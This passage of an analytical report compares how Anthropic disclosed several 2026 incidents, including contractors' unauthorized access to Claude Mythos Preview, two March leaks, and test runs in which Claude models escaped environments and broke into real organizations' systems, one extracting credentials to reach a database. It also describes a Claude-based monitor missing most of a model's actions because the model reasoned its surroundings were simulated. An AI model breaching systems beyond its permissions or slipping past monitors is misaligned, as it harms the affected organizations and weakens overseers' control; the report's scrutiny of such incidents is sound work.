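The strongest reason for voluntary notice is that some recipients could have acted on it. A partner could have checked its own keys for unfamiliar use, replaced them as a precaution, and warned staff to expect people asking for access. The NSA could have paused sensitive work for a few hours until Anthropic confirmed that the two systems were separate. CISA could have told infrastructure operators whether they needed to worry while the press was reporting that strangers had a dangerous hacking tool.

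Notifying partners and government users also helps keep their trust. Anthropic was asking governments and companies to run the model on some of their most sensitive software, and it wanted to add dozens more organizations. A security chief who learns about a problem from Bloomberg may reasonably wonder whether Anthropic has failed to disclose others.

After finding that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests, Anthropic tried to reach all three, two of which had not noticed anything, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic had an obvious duty to tell those organizations because they had suffered an intrusion. The April access had no known victim of that kind, so a company that considers only victims might conclude that it had no one to notify.

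Anthropic's rules might show whether it thinks that way, but they are not public. In a September letter about the incidents during tests, Congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that the company had not fully answered his question about when its staff must report an incident to affected parties and the government.

Anthropic's reasons for saying little in public on the first day also apply to private notices, and there are others. An agency that receives an alarming but mistaken notice might stop using the model and fail to find flaws in its systems, even though the incident never affected it. Police may also ask a company to stay quiet while they identify suspects. A message to about 50 partners is also likely to leak.

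Most of these reasons apply to the details of the incident but not to the fact that it happened. Bloomberg had already published the allegation and described the access route, so a leaked notice without technical details would have revealed little new information.

Anthropic could reasonably have sent partners and government users a short message within a day or two, saying that it had ended the unauthorized use and had so far seen no sign that their accounts were affected. It could have told the government testers about the missing filters separately, because that information was more sensitive and fewer people needed it.

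Anthropic may have done all of this privately. If the California bulletin is accurate, the company told someone within a week that it had revoked the access, so it could have told its partners the same thing without further investigation.

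## Comparison with Anthropic's other 2026 incident investigations

Anthropic published far more about a set of failed cybersecurity tests in July than about the April access to Claude Mythos Preview. Within a week of starting to review those tests, it published how many test runs it checked, which outside company built the tests, and when it told the victims. After two leaks in March, it named a cause for each almost immediately but published no investigation. Some differences between these cases could justify saying less about the April access, but Anthropic has not publicly given any of them as its reason.

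### The two leaks in March

The public first learned of Mythos from a leak, 12 days before the launch. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026) reported on March 26 that close to 3,000 unpublished files linked to Anthropic's blog, including a draft post about the model, were open to anyone who knew how to request them.

Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS configuration", referring to the content management system it used to publish its website. The system made every uploaded file public unless somebody marked it private. Fortune (2026) reported that it alerted Anthropic that day, and that the company then stopped the public from searching the store and retrieving documents. Nolan's article doesn't mention any change to the public-by-default setting, and that setting could cause the same mistake again.

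Five days later, Anthropic accidentally released a debugging file in an update to Claude Code, its programming tool. The file pointed to an archive of the tool's full source code on Anthropic's cloud storage, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Developers copied the code across GitHub within hours. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the leak contained nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines, and that the faulty version was no longer available to download.

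Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". In ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, traced it to a manual step in the release process. He said his team had made "a few improvements to the automation" and that more were coming, but he did not describe them.

Anthropic named a cause in its first response to each March leak, but took until August to name one for the April access. The March leaks were much easier to investigate because anyone could open the leaked files, which left no allegation to verify, and Anthropic could inspect its own settings and release process. In April, it had to check an anonymous source's claim about a vendor environment.

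The March leaks also show that Anthropic usually responded to incidents that spring with a short statement to reporters. Its first response to the April access followed this practice but contained less information.

### The July review of cybersecurity tests

Anthropic handled its next major incident very differently. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the work went quickly:

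- July 23: Anthropic began reviewing transcripts and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day.
- July 24: It identified three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.
- July 27: It notified the three organizations and Irregular, the outside company whose test environment the models had been using.
- July 30: It published its findings.

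Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The three incidents occurred in six of them. The models involved were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model that Anthropic did not intend to release. In the most serious case, Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

According to the July post, Anthropic and Irregular had left the test machines connected to the internet because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic wrote that checking every internet connection beforehand and watching the test logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It has published no similar account of which checks could have caught the contractors in April.

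Anthropic (2026) then published a much longer follow-up, which Infosecurity Magazine dates to September 9. It disclosed a fourth incident, which happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. All four incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner.

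The discovery led Anthropic to search roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as in July. An automated scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

The method Anthropic described has a possible weakness because it used Claude to judge Claude's behavior, and the follow-up contains evidence that this can fail. Anthropic tested whether one of its routine monitors, which also runs on a Claude model, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic hid that reasoning from the monitor, the share rose to about 50 percent. The search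 of 481 million transcripts was a separate process and may not have the same flaw, but this result is a good reason not to treat the search as conclusive.

### What early publication cost

Anthropic's first account of the tests omitted an incident. The company said it missed the incident partly because it wanted to publish quickly and so relied on an automated search in July.

Anthropic's July account was also too favorable to the models. The company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well models' behavior matches what their developers intend), and wrote that the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and acted recklessly, and it said it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed.

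These corrections support part of the case for saying little early on. But Anthropic had introduced the July post as its "current understanding" and promised to update it if details changed. It did update the post, and in the meantime the two organizations it had reached could start repairing their systems.

The July disclosure still left outsiders dependent on Anthropic for important facts. Congressman Greg Casar objected to Anthropic's assurance that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the incidents. He wrote that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim while it withheld the logs. Anthropic has since published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident. In July it said it couldn't yet release the other transcripts because it had to protect the affected organizations.

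### The April access on the same points

The table compares what Anthropic made public about each incident. The April entries rely on The Next Web's and thezvi's accounts of Anthropic's August Risk Report.

| Point | Draft posts, March | Claude Code, March | April access | Cybersecurity tests, July to September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause named | Configuration error | Manual release step | Flaw that exposed an API key | Misunderstanding with Irregular; later also the models' misbehavior |
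| Method of review | None published | None published | Anthropic reviewed logs; no details known | Two-stage search of transcripts |
| Scope in numbers | None from Anthropic; outsiders counted close to 3,000 files | None from Anthropic; outsiders counted more than 512,000 lines | "A few" contractors; about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview | Four incidents in seven test runs; about 481 million transcripts searched |
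| Affected parties told | None known | None known | None known | All affected parties, according to Anthropic |
| Fixes listed | Closed public access | Improved automation | Closed the access route | Live monitoring, stronger isolation and rules for outside testers |
| Outside review | None known | None known | None known | Agreement with METR |

Anthropic's account of the April access compares best in how it explains the cause. A flaw that exposed a key is about as specific an explanation as a misunderstanding that left an internet connection open. Anthropic did not say exactly who had made the mistake in either case, but it wrote in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is hard to read as blaming Irregular.

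The April disclosure falls furthest short in its method of review. According to thezvi, Anthropic reviewed the logs of the contractors' access and judged the risk to be low. But the passage describing this comes from the Risk Report's section on chemical and biological weapons, and thezvi found it odd that the report didn't treat cyberattacks as a core threat. The "low" rating may therefore refer only to biological weapons. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, so whether anyone used it for hacking matters more, and the rating may not cover that. The possibility of distillation worried thezvi most.

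In the same report, Anthropic gave detailed figures for its review of the period when the biological-weapons filters were off. Neither The Next Web nor thezvi mentions comparable figures for the stolen key. The format of the report can't explain the difference, because the two failures involved the same platforms and the same kind of vendor.

The lists of fixes differ nearly as much. For the tests, Anthropic described a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its riskiest internal tests to more strongly isolated systems and paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models until it had new rules for them. Other companies could copy these measures, but they can learn much less from knowing that Anthropic closed an access route in April.

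METR's agreement to conduct an outside review gave it access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to employees, whom Anthropic allowed to share confidential information. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend. Preparing for the review led Anthropic to the fourth incident before METR had reported anything. Anthropic might also have found more in April if it had been required to assemble every relevant log for an outside reviewer.

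Anthropic published its findings about the tests a week after beginning its review, but the August report came almost four months after Bloomberg's story.

Outsiders prompted Anthropic's response in all four cases. Fortune alerted it to the draft posts, a researcher found the Claude Code file, someone sent a tip about the contractors, and OpenAI's disclosure led to the review of the tests. Anthropic called the review proactive, which is fair because none of the affected organizations had contacted it. But the earliest of the first three incidents dated from April, so Anthropic's own monitoring had missed them for up to three months.

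Anthropic may also have been unusually open in July by its own standards. The August report includes a Claude model's review of part of its contents, and the review criticizes the company for redacting an entire incident. According to the review, that incident was among the most informative about alignment, and Anthropic could have published a version without the sensitive details. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. There is no indication that the redacted incident is connected to the April access, but the redaction shows that the company doesn't always publish what it finds.

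### Possible reasons for saying less about April

A vendor's contract may have required confidentiality, but this is conjecture, since Anthropic has not cited such a contract and its agreements with vendors are not public. Such a requirement would be a good explanation for why Anthropic named Irregular but not the vendors in April, especially as Irregular worked with Anthropic on the July review. It doesn't explain the missing method and numbers well, because Anthropic's July post described what had happened to the hacked organizations without naming them.

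Legal action against the contractors is also conjecture, because no lawsuit or prosecution is publicly known. It is documented, however, that people were responsible in April and models in July. A person can sue for defamation, contest a dismissal or destroy evidence after learning of an investigation, so lawyers might reasonably have advised Anthropic to say nothing about individuals for months, and perhaps to hold back the logs as evidence. This reason also explains some omissions better than others, since the total number of requests would identify nobody.

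There is more evidence that another company held some of the records. The vendors had vetted the people on the feedback platforms, so they probably held the files needed to identify them. Any suggestion that a vendor was slow to share its records, or refused to, is conjecture. Anthropic had at least some of the evidence itself, since it reviewed logs of the access. The July tests had also run in another company's environment, and Irregular was still running its own investigation when Anthropic published.

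The best-documented difference is the harm. In the July incidents, models broke into real organizations, which needed to know so that they could repair their systems, while the April access had no known victims. This is a good reason to treat the July incidents as more urgent. Anthropic also could not have kept them private for long, because the organizations it notified could have gone public themselves.

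Anthropic may also have expected its July post to help its reputation, though this too is conjecture. The post listed differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, most of which favored Anthropic. Confirming the April access would have offered no such comparison, and it would have embarrassed a company that had just called the model too dangerous to release.
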